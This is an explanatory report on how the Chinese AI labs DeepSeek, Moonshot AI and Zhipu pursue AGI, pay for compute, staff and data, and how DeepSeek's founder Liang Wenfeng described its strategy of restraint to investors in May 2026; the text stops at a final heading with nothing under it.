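# DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu: how Chinese AI labs pursue AGI, pay for it, and compare with Western labs

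## What these labs are and what it costs to pursue AGI

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are Chinese companies that train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools. The founders of all three say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Each lab defines AGI slightly differently. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, emphasizes long tasks and says that once a model can finish them, AI will have taken up an occupation. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates part of the January 2026 Beijing summit where Tang made these remarks.

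All three companies also offer products. DeepSeek runs a free chatbot and charges developers to use its models, while Moonshot and Zhipu go after paying customers more actively. The products may be the real business, with AGI as the slogan, or they may fund research that the founders would want to do anyway. Companies of either kind could publish the same mission statement, so where they get their money and how they spend it are better evidence of their aims.

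### The three labs and their rivals

Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. Its models are also called DeepSeek, and one of them, R1, made the company famous outside China in January 2025. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek is interested only in work that makes its models more intelligent, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). In its second funding round, which became public in October 2026, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). Those figures come from unnamed sources quoted in foreign media, whose reports 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* relayed to Chinese readers.

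Yang Zhilin, a researcher who had worked at Google and Meta, founded the Beijing company Moonshot AI on 17 April 2023 with three other graduates of Tsinghua University. Its models and chatbot are called Kimi. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Moonshot was worth $300 million two months after its founding, according to 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026). By October 2026 it was worth about $50 billion and planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, as 赵 reports in *中国AI双雄冲刺港股*.

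Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, is the oldest of the three and is also based in Beijing. Tang Jie and colleagues at Tsinghua spun it off from the university in 2019, and Tang is now its chief scientist. Its models are called GLM, and the newest, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November 2026. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$52.8 billion, according to 东方财富网's *不到半年暴涨18倍！智谱市值破10000亿港元！* (2026), and by 22 June its market value had passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion). In early September it stood at $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). That figure is only a rough guide to its current value because the share price has moved sharply since. According to the short market notices that accompany 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*, the shares fell more than 11% during trading on 25 November, rose more than 20%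 two days later and rose more than 12% on 4 December.

The three values are not quite comparable. A private company's value is the price a few investors agreed on once, often with special terms, while Zhipu's is its stock market value on a given day.

In China, the three labs compete with much larger companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, develops the Qwen models, and Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, has its own model team. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, somewhat fewer than Kimi K3, and in August 2026 ByteDance was discussing whether to train a model with more than 5 trillion, according to headlines listed beside 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Two of these competitors are also investors in the labs, as Alibaba and Tencent both own part of Moonshot and Tencent put money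 into DeepSeek's second round.

The labs measure themselves against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind abroad. Feng reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026) that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world in June 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on Code Arena, which ranks models by their web-development work. Kimi K3 matched leading OpenAI and Anthropic products on some tests, according to 赵. A high rank on one list doesn't prove general parity, but it is enough to count all three as frontier labs, meaning companies that train general-purpose models at or near the best level available at the time.

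### What a frontier lab spends money on

The largest expense is compute, meaning the chips and running time available for training and serving models. In a training run, a lab feeds a model huge amounts of text and other data, and the chips adjust the model's parameters step by step until it predicts the data well. The lab has to pay for this before the model earns anything, and also for earlier experiments, most of which never become a product. Researchers reduce the cost of experiments by trying ideas on small models. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, told the Beijing summit that his team used a 1.8-billion-parameter model for such trials because it could not afford to run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter one.

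Chips are especially expensive in China, where US export controls restrict supply. 钛媒体 reports that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from 15 million yuan to about 19 million yuan in 2026, more than five times the price in most other countries. At that price, all of DeepSeek's second funding round would buy roughly 5,500 servers, or 44,000 chips, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff.

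Serving users takes compute as well. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and labs measure and price usage by the token. Developers usually build on a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send tokens to the lab's servers and get tokens back for a fee. Token use is much higher with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 could make two or three hundred tool calls in one task, according to ChinaTalk's summary of Yang's talk, and the model has to process more tokens at every call.

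Once an ordinary software company has written its program, serving another customer costs it very little, but an AI company needs more chips for each increase in use. 晚点LatePost reports that Moonshot's better model, K3, attracted more customers than the company could serve, so it stopped taking new subscribers for a time and kept its compute for those who had already paid.

The same shortage can limit research. Lin said in January 2026 that meeting delivery requirements already used up the vast majority of the Qwen team's compute, whereas OpenAI and other US labs put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. Lin is an outsider to the American labs, so this may overstate the contrast. But Alibaba is far richer than any of the three start-ups, and if serving customers leaves its researchers short of compute, a smaller lab with a popular product probably has the same problem.

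Training data is a further cost. Models learn a great deal from internet text, but labs also need labelled data, meaning examples that come with a correct answer or a judgement of quality. Paying experts to write these is slow and expensive. For programming, automatic tests can partly replace human judges. According to Tang, after Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users complained that the model could not build a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Zhipu's researchers then collected many programming environments, in which software can check whether code runs as it should, and trained the model by rewarding the attempts that passed. They also gave it a set of example answers to imitate. This method moves part of the cost from labelling to engineering, because engineers still have to build the environments and write the tests.

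The last large cost is researchers' pay. Few people know how to run a large training project, and they move between companies. Yao Shunyu, who spoke at the same summit for Tencent, had come from OpenAI. In September 2026 华尔街见闻, the financial site that published 赵's article, ran another on the contest for AI staff, with a headline about pay ranging from 5,000 yuan a day for interns to more than 100 million yuan a year. Those figures are presumably the extremes, but they suggest why a lab that wants to keep its best people needs either a lot of cash or shares that the staff expect to rise.

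From January to July 2026, DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025, and spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, or 23 yuan for each yuan of revenue. Its net loss was much smaller, a little over 700 million yuan, probably because accounting rules spread the price of a server over the years of its use. 钛媒体 also reports a gross margin of 44.6%, so DeepSeek kept a bit less than half of what customers paid after the direct costs of serving them. Revenue from users can therefore cover those costs, at least at DeepSeek's present prices, but it cannot yet pay for the research as well. Gross profit for the seven months was about 212 million yuan, enough to buy eleven of the Nvidia servers.

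### Who pays, and what they can ask for

Frontier labs get money from four sources: a rich owner, a parent company, outside investors and customers. Most labs combine several, and the mix matters because each payer can ask for something different.

A rich owner faces the fewest demands from others. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money when DeepSeek raised roughly 50 billion in its first funding round in June 2026, according to Jiang. Such an owner can go without revenue for years, let researchers pursue ideas that may fail, and turn down profitable products that would distract them. But the arrangement depends on one person's judgement and fortune, and others have little power to correct a mistake. The fortune may also be too small. At DeepSeek's rate of infrastructure spending in early 2026, Liang's 20 billion yuan would last about thirteen months.

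A parent company usually has more money and existing businesses to protect. Google pays for Google DeepMind, and Alibaba pays for Qwen. The parent can ask the lab to build what its other divisions need, and it can move chips or staff elsewhere when priorities change. Lin describes a milder form of this at Qwen, where much of the team's work is closely tied to Alibaba's cloud customers. Alongside its main models, the team supplies them with safety filters and with tools that turn text into numbers for search. This doesn't rule out AGI research, but the researchers share their time and chips with a business whose needs are more immediate.

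Outside investors buy a share of the company and normally expect votes, regular financial figures and, after some years, a chance to sell at a profit, either to another buyer or through a stock-market listing. The terms depend on each side's bargaining power. DeepSeek got most of its first-round investors to give up their votes and leave their money in for five years, which few start-ups could do. Some investors also want more than profit. Technology companies supplied about 42% of DeepSeek's second round and state investors 27%. A chipmaker or a government may care more about who uses Chinese chips than about the return on its stake.

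Moonshot's founder, Yang, said at the end of 2025 that the company was in no hurry to list, but by early September 2026 it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. 晚点LatePost attributes the change to the cost of compute, which forces the company to keep raising money as its models and sales grow. A listing would give Moonshot access to more capital, but its shareholders could then sell on any trading day and would see its accounts at regular intervals, as Zhipu's already do.

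Customers want a model that does their work today, at a price no higher than a rival's. They do not ask for voting rights, but they can leave quickly if they do not get what they want. Leaving is easier when the lab publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, because another company can host the same model and charge less than the lab that made it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish open-weight models.

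Revenue from customers is growing fast, though the reported figures measure different things. Companies often quote annualised revenue, which is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a year. Moonshot's rose from $300 million in June 2026 to about $1 billion in October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Zhipu reported actual revenue of 954 million yuan (about $143 million) for the first half of 2026, then an annualised figure of $1.6 billion in August. If the August figure is one month's revenue times twelve, Zhipu earned nearly as much in that month as in the previous six. 晚点LatePost notes that the company has not made clear whether it calculated the figure this way or used a stricter measure that counts only recurring income, such as subscriptions.

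Paying customers also influence what the labs research. The users who wanted a zombie game pushed Zhipu's researchers towards harder programming tasks, and Tang considers programming one of the basic abilities that could lead to a more general intelligence. In this case, commercial demand also served the long-term goal. It is less likely to do so for work on long-term memory or continual learning, the ability of a model to keep acquiring knowledge from its work after training. Yao said at the summit that people do not yet know how to solve these problems, or whether they can, and that researchers in China still prefer safer ones. Customers have little reason to pay for years of such work, but an owner who wants AGI for its own sake might.

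## DeepSeek from 2023 to 2025: a lab paid for by a hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng and several college friends founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, in 2015. It uses computer models rather than human traders to choose what to buy and sell. By the end of 2021 it managed more than $13 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025). A fund's assets mostly belong to its clients, so High-Flyer had only its own income from fees and trading to spend on AI.

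Much of that income went on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The purchases grew step by step, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the first of Lily Yu's (于丽丽) two interviews with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves. High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019. Its first large cluster, Firefly I, held 1,100 and cost around 200 million yuan. In 2021 it put 1 billion yuan into Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The US government began restricting exports of such chips to China the following year. "We didn't take him seriously," recalled one of Liang's business partners, quoted in Ma's *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (2025). The partner had assumed that only a company like ByteDance or Alibaba could build a cluster of that size.

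Liang told Waves that curiosity drove the purchases and that trading alone would have needed only a few cards. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), the engineers' own account, makes the cluster look less like a plan for AGI. It explains that they designed Firefly II for the models then in common use, most of which had fewer than a billion parameters. They chose a version of the A100 that fits ordinary server slots. It ran at about 83% of the speed of the chips in Nvidia's standard system, but each server cost 60% as much, and a simpler network brought the price of the whole cluster down to roughly half. When large language models arrived, the engineers had to add faster links between pairs of chips. Liang had bought general computing capacity because he could afford it, and the export limits then made it much harder for anyone else in China to do the same.

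In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and a month later it set up DeepSeek as a separate company. Lazarus connects the move to regulatory pressure on the fund, whose assets had reportedly shrunk to $8 billion by early 2025. That pressure would have given High-Flyer a reason to look for another business, but it can't explain the whole project, because Liang had bought the chips by 2021, when the fund was much larger.

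### What Liang said in 2023 and 2024

Before R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang mostly stayed out of public view apart from the two Waves interviews, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. The interviews are a limited record, but a useful one because he gave both before DeepSeek had a popular app, so he wasn't defending how he had treated its users.

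In May 2023 he said, "We're going to do AGI." He suspected that human thinking is largely a language process, in which case a language model could be the start of a human-like intelligence. DeepSeek would do research rather than rush to build applications. He knew this would be more expensive than copying a published model, which takes a few training runs, because research requires many experiments and comparisons.

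Liang said High-Flyer had an adequate research budget and could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He had approached venture capitalists too, but thought a lab that put research first would struggle to get their money, because they wanted products on the market soon and needed a way to sell their stakes eventually. DeepSeek therefore started without outside investors partly because it couldn't find any who would accept its terms. When asked, Liang said there was probably no commercial reason to do basic research.

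By the second interview, in July 2024, Liang had no short-term plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he told Yu; the problem was the US ban on advanced chips. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. These rough guesses help explain his impatience with imitation. A company that wanted to ship an application could sensibly copy Llama, Meta's open-weight model, but a lab that wanted AGI and was short of chips had to find better designs of its own. Liang thought the real gap between China and the United States was "the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the year or two that people often cited.

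His case for open release changed between the two interviews. In 2023 he wanted to stop a few companies from monopolising the technology, and he thought DeepSeek could publish most of its results and still do some business. In 2024 he talked more about staff. He argued that secrecy would protect a lead only for a while, and that the lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. Publishing helped to attract and keep researchers, in his view, because they enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open release "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", though attracting scarce researchers also has commercial value. He also promised that DeepSeek would not move to closed models.

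He said that if DeepSeek needed products later, "nothing stops us from working on applications". He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years.

### What the fund's money made possible

The best example of research without a deadline is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek used in its V2 model in May 2024. As a language model writes, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, these numbers fill up the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores a much shorter, compressed list and recovers what the model needs from it. According to Yu, this cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design required.

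The idea came from one young researcher's interest in how such mechanisms had evolved, and a team then spent months making it work. An AI researcher told Yu that most companies would have stopped such a project when it came up for a decision, because few people had the confidence to change that part of the model. DeepSeek could afford months of work with an uncertain result. Its success also eased the chip shortage, because each chip could now serve more users.

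Liang staffed this kind of work mostly with new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their degrees, and people a few years out of university. Nobody on the V2 team had come back from a job abroad. Anyone could use the training cluster without asking permission, and management gave an idea more resources once it looked promising. By contrast, Lin Junyang said that delivery to customers took up most of the compute at Alibaba's Qwen. Ma reports that DeepSeek's pay was on the scale of ByteDance's, which is hard for a start-up without a rich owner.

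DeepSeek published a lot of what it learned. It described V2, V3 and R1 in long technical papers, and in September 2025 *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). But DeepSeek did not release its training data, which is why *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) does not count the model as fully open source. The fund's money made publication easier because no outside shareholder could object, but Moonshot and Zhipu also release their models' weights, even though both have outside investors.

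### R1 and the "$6 million" model

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many steps of working before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training V3, its general model from December 2024, with reinforcement learning, in which the model tried problems repeatedly and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version, the model came to use words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" five to seven times as often in its working.

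In the tests reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. R1 scored 65.9% on a set of programming problems against o1's 63.4%, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions against o1's 75.7%. It did much worse than o1 on short factual questions, scoring 30.1% against 47.0%.

Investors cared more about the training cost. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January because a strong model apparently trained for less than $6 million raised doubts about the hundreds of billions of dollars that US companies planned to spend on AI.

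The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and describes V3 rather than R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China under the export rules. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek multiplied this total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour and got $5.576 million. R1's own training added 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rate.

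DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph that the sum left out earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. A rental price for one run also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. High-Flyer had spent about 1.2 billion yuan on its two Firefly clusters, roughly $180 million at the time and some thirty times the sum DeepSeek gave for V3. Before training R1, DeepSeek used those older chips, A100s, to test its method on a smaller model, which the $294,000 doesn't cover either. DeepSeek also tuned V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier model in the R1 series, which it had to train first.

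Some critics called the figure exaggerated or false, but the number of GPU hours, at least, looks plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours from the model's size and the amount of training text, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Meta needed 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

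Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, alleged that DeepSeek had more advanced chips than US rules allowed. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Neither claim contradicts the V3 figure, because a lab can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. It was a mistake to treat the price of that run as the price of building a lab that could do it.

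### What happened to the app's users

DeepSeek's free chatbot overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store within about two weeks. A document from China's Ministry of Commerce reports 16 million downloads in the first 18 days, about twice ChatGPT's number over the same length of time, and more than 30 million daily users on 1 February 2025. The data firm QuestMobile counted over 180 million monthly users that February. iResearch, which counts devices, got lower numbers, with 18.9 million in January and more than 100 million by March (李, 2025, *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告*).

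By August 2025 DeepSeek had lost its lead to ByteDance's Doubao, which had 157 million monthly users, and DeepSeek was still losing market share (Chow, *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*). In May 2026 QuestMobile counted 382 million users for Doubao, 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek (TechNode, *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users*, 2026). By September Doubao had 419 million and DeepSeek had fallen to 123 million (杨, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, 2026). DeepSeek was then about a third below its early peak, even though the market had grown quickly.

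DeepSeek's remaining users spent an average of 136.7 minutes in the app in September 2026, slightly more than Doubao's users and 9.5% more than in June, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

DeepSeek did little to win the others back. Its larger Chinese rivals were already running showy marketing campaigns before R1, and Doubao and Qwen later added paid versions. DeepSeek kept its chatbot free and put little work into it. Liang later told investors that the company had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 and had deliberately left many products unimproved, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

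### Did DeepSeek choose this, or did it lack the chips?

Liang's explanation is flattering to DeepSeek. A more mundane one is that the company may have lacked the chips or staff to serve a huge audience. Liang complained about the chip bans in 2024, and in 2023 DeepSeek was so short of people that it planned to borrow some from High-Flyer.

DeepSeek's own figures allow a rough check of the shortage explanation. In February 2025 it calculated a theoretical daily income of $562,027 and a profit of 545% on costs, according to figures cited by ChinaTalk. It actually earned much less, because the calculation priced every token at R1's full rate, although its chatbot was free, V3 was cheaper and it gave off-peak discounts. Its costs came to about $87,000 a day. At $2 per GPU hour, the rate DeepSeek used in its papers, that would rent around 1,800 chips running day and night, nearly as many as it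 had used to train V3. Doubling the service would have taken about as many again. A lab with a few thousand modern chips would have had to give up much of its research to do that, but a lab with Patel's 50,000 could have done it easily. The shortage explanation therefore depends on how many chips DeepSeek had, which outsiders have only guessed at.

Because DeepSeek's models had open weights, other companies could run them and serve some of the demand. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao, for example, gained many users after it added R1.

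A chip shortage doesn't explain why the app stayed free, though. A company that had too few chips and needed income would normally charge, or reserve capacity for paying users, as Moonshot did when demand for K3 exceeded its capacity. DeepSeek also had far more money by mid-2026, after it began taking outside investment, but its monthly user count still fell between May and September. Four months is too short to settle the matter, since new chips take time to arrive, and Doubao might have pulled ahead whatever DeepSeek did.

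Both explanations are probably partly right. DeepSeek probably couldn't have served as many users as Doubao had in 2025, but it also passed up income from the users it did serve, which it could afford to do because it had High-Flyer's money.

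## What DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026

On 20 May 2026 Liang Wenfeng held an online meeting with the investors in DeepSeek's first funding round. Most of them had never met him in person, according to Liu's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026). In a meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes, Liang spent about two and a half hours explaining why DeepSeek exists and how it expects to reach AGI, then took questions for about an hour. A transcript spread across Chinese social media in late July. It is the most detailed account of his aims since the two Waves interviews, and the first from the period when outside investors had money in the company.

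### How far to trust the transcript

DeepSeek did not officially confirm the document's authenticity (Feng, 2026). The business site 虎嗅网 published the whole text on 23 July as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). It warned at the top that speech-recognition software had produced the text, that an AI had tidied it up without marking who was speaking, and that names and figures might be wrong. 虎嗅网 had not obtained the recording, and Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

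The main support comes from *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, by National Business Daily reporters 李 and 温 (2026). They checked their copy with an unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek, and it told them that the meeting took place in May and that the content was credible. This is a single source, though it probably had people in the meeting.

Reports from before the leak also match the transcript. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* relays a May Bloomberg report that Liang put AGI and open models ahead of short-term revenue. Liu's article, from 18 June, contains several of the transcript's most memorable remarks in nearly the same words. A source told Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, that Liang had no interest in anything that didn't make models more intelligent. A forger could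 have started from these reports, but would still have had to invent hours of technical discussion that convinced an investor. The general argument is very probably Liang's, though the exact words and numbers are less certain.

Some of the errors are easy to spot. Liang appears to discuss the price of "V3.2 Flash", although the models DeepSeek released that April were V4-Pro and V4-Flash. In the partial English translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, an investor asks about coding agents that reach "office" or "MIS" level. "Office" is probably a mishearing of Opus, one of Anthropic's models, and "MIS" is probably a rival's model too. The translators take "MIS" for one of DeepSeek's training tools, but it makes little sense to compare a coding agent with a training tool.

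### The argument for restraint

Liang calls his strategy "restraint", and his argument for it starts with the size of the market. He suggested that AI could eventually account for 10% of economic output, or 20% in another version of the example. A company that sells ordinary software in a market of a few billion dollars a year might lose most of its income by giving the software away. But Liang thinks the AI market is so large that no company could keep it to itself anyway, and any that tried would provoke resistance and competition.

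He argued that a company that wants AI revenue worth 5% of GDP will lose to one that wants 1%, which will lose to one that wants 0.1%. Customers get much the same product from each, so they choose the one that charges less. This has a limit, because a company that earns too little can't survive.

Even a tiny share of such a market would make DeepSeek very rich, so Liang sees no point in planning now how to get a bigger share. His concern is whether DeepSeek builds AGI at all, and he judges each decision by whether it makes that more likely. In 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks from the meeting, he describes restraint as giving some things up in exchange for others.

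Liang thinks that in exchange, DeepSeek's staff feel their work is useful, which holds the team together, and the company makes fewer enemies. When DeepSeek cut the price of one model by three quarters, people cheered in the company chat. Liang said he would gladly help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot improve their models, as long as they didn't poach his employees. Open release is part of the same policy, and he contrasted it with Zhipu's, which he thought the company felt forced into. He admitted that openness costs DeepSeek little only because it keeps its profit margins moderate.

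Modest companies can compete with greedy ones only if their models are close substitutes. Liang expects them to be. He told the investors that competitors would eventually differ in cost, in how early they reached a given level, and to a lesser degree in user experience. But he also expects AI to speed up AI research. If that effect is strong, the first lab to benefit could get so far ahead that no modest competitor would have anything comparable to sell. Liang would presumably reply that the change will be gradual, as he said several times, but a gradual change can still widen a lead.

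He cited DeepSeek itself as evidence that restraint works. He told the investors that it started with little money, few chips and no reputation, just "a group of very ordinary people", so something else must explain its success. This account leaves out High-Flyer's chip cluster and research budget, which DeepSeek could draw on from the start. DeepSeek had far fewer resources than ByteDance or Google, but very few start-ups have begun with so much.

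### What DeepSeek turns down

Restraint also means leaving most of the AI industry to others. Liang listed several popular lines of work and gave a reason for refusing or postponing each.

| Work | DeepSeek's position | Liang's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A "super-app" to rival ByteDance or Tencent | Keeps its chatbot running at low cost but doesn't fight for users | Far bigger opportunities will come later |
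| Video and 3D generation | Won't do it | It has little to do with making models more intelligent |
| World models, which learn to predict how an environment changes | Won't do it at this stage | They don't yet raise the upper limit of intelligence |
| Agents for one industry, such as finance or medicine | Low priority | A general agent should come first, starting with coding, which has many uses |
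| Models that handle images as well as text | Will build them | They matter to users, but are a component of intelligence, like search |
| Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact | Will work on it, but not as a priority | It is a product problem that better training can reduce |

Liang compared the consumer market of 2025 and the business market of 2026 to sesame seeds, and said a watermelon lay further down the road. DeepSeek would pick up the seeds within reach but wouldn't stop for them. He also distrusted long-range product plans, saying that discussing product lines at any time in the past three years would have been a waste of time because the technology changed too fast for anyone to foresee what would sell.

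Liang's refusal to enter video generation is the best evidence that he means this. In the transcript he calls it a good business but says it isn't on DeepSeek's route to AGI. Not building a super-app is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek may not have had enough chips for one. Liang also exaggerated how well the neglected chatbot had done. He said DeepSeek couldn't have driven its users away even if it had tried, but by QuestMobile's count it had lost more than a quarter of them since February 2025.

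Giving hallucinations low priority hurts people who already use the models. A bank or hospital that pays for answers would probably rank accuracy near the top of its requirements. Liang acknowledged that hallucinations hurt users, and thought the industry could reduce them but hadn't put much effort into it.

### The road to AGI

Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase, with each step depending on the ones below. He said the first step after the basic language model came in 2025 with chain-of-thought reasoning, the method behind R1. It lifted models above the best humans at olympiad mathematics and programming, he said, but couldn't lead to AGI by itself. The step for 2026 is agents, which build on that reasoning. He expects agents to reach a limit as well, because they still can't replace an employee.

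The missing ability is continual learning. Liang gave the example of a new recruit who has spent two months getting to know a company. A manager can tell the recruit to fetch Wang and expect it to happen, but an AI needs someone to explain who Wang is, what Wang does and where to look. Liang believes current models already outperform people when the models have complete instructions and all the background, but nobody can write down everything an employee picks up over months or years. A model that kept learning on the job could pick up this background itself. He said only a model with this ability would deserve to be called the next generation, and that until then DeepSeek could make its models cheaper, better and faster.

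Liang expects that once a model can learn continually, it will be able to do everything people can do, including developing its own successor. Others often call this point a singularity, the moment when AI begins to improve itself at great speed. Liang used the word but expects a long, gradual change with "no critical point". He still thinks the change will be non-linear, because each improvement in AI helps researchers make further ones.

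The last step is embodied intelligence, meaning robots that can do housework or look after old people. Liang considers it unavoidable because most of what people need in daily life is physical. He puts it last because building capable robots now would take enormous amounts of data and labour, whereas an AI that can do research could do much of the work later.

This order probably explains a confusing passage in The Low Down's translation, where Liang appears to say that DeepSeek will solve continual learning first and "general intelligence" afterwards, because building general intelligence by hand is tiring and needs a lot of data and labour. He makes the same complaint about robots earlier in the transcript, so the software, or the AI that edited its output, most likely turned "embodied intelligence" into "general intelligence". Read literally, the passage would mean that AGI was a separate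 project DeepSeek had put off.

One investor questioned the order. He or she argued that life evolved in the physical world for billions of years before humans had language, perhaps a hundred thousand years ago, so an AI might need to understand that world before it could get much further. Liang agreed that AI would have to enter the physical world eventually but saw no limit yet to what larger language models could do. His order still depends on his belief from 2023 that human thinking is largely a language process. If the investor is right, DeepSeek will need to work on understanding the physical world sooner than it expects.

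The larger uncertainty is continual learning itself, for which Liang gave no date. He said that nobody had found a method that worked and that none of DeepSeek's own promising ideas had succeeded so far. Every step above it therefore depends on a discovery that may take a year or decades.

### Why the next model is for DeepSeek's own staff

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's next model should be useful to DeepSeek first. If it helps the researchers work faster, they can finish the following version sooner, and that version should help them more. He called this the fastest route to AGI. A model that is good for DeepSeek will probably be good for others too, but their needs come second. He admitted that this was an odd way to think about a product.

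In May 2026 the models still worked alongside people rather than on their own, but Liang said they were already very useful and that DeepSeek now needed AI to help it build AGI. He is interested in coding agents for the same reason. AI researchers spend much of their day writing and testing code, so a better coding agent speeds up the lab's work and also gives it a product to sell. TechNode also noted both benefits in its summary.

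The policy lets DeepSeek's researchers judge a model on their own work every day instead of waiting for customers to complain. But they are unusual users, and a model that suits them might be excellent at programming and still get a simple fact wrong for someone using the free chatbot. This fits the low priority that Liang gives to hallucinations.

### How DeepSeek organises its research

DeepSeek sets no performance targets. Liang said that a shared vision holds the company together, although nobody has written it down and employees may each understand it a little differently. He described two kinds of work. Management assigns the first kind, which includes anything that needs many people, such as releasing a new model, where everyone gets a part. Liang wants this work to take no more than half of employees' time. In the rest, they study whatever they think is important, and they need no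 one's approval as long as DeepSeek has enough compute for the idea.

Staff rarely work overtime, which is unusual in Chinese technology companies. Liang said people need a relaxed environment to have good ideas, and that a company that turns down most projects has less to do. ChinaTalk connects this to his belief that a person can concentrate for only six to eight hours a day.

Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving method, grew out of one young researcher's curiosity and free time. Liang hopes that continual learning will come about in a similar way. He compared the search to a lucky dip, because anyone can try and nobody knows who will succeed. He said the search needs ideas and discussion, but very few chips and no full-time team.

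Liang called continual learning the next great obstacle, yet he assigned it almost no dedicated resources. Half of the core researchers, whom he described as DeepSeek's most important people, were labelling data. Labelling improves the current kind of model, including the coding agents that customers want. Liang saw no conflict, because he counts agents as a step towards AGI and thinks that, at this stage, progress in AI comes down to labelled data. He may be right, but a lab that only wanted to catch up with Anthropic's products might use its researchers' time in much the same way.

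Liang said that as DeepSeek hired more people, some departments would need a stricter hierarchy, while others could stay loose. He had already begun reorganising because some work could no longer move forward without it. The free half of the week was therefore an aim for a small company, and he did not guarantee that it would last as DeepSeek grew.

### Commitment and pitch

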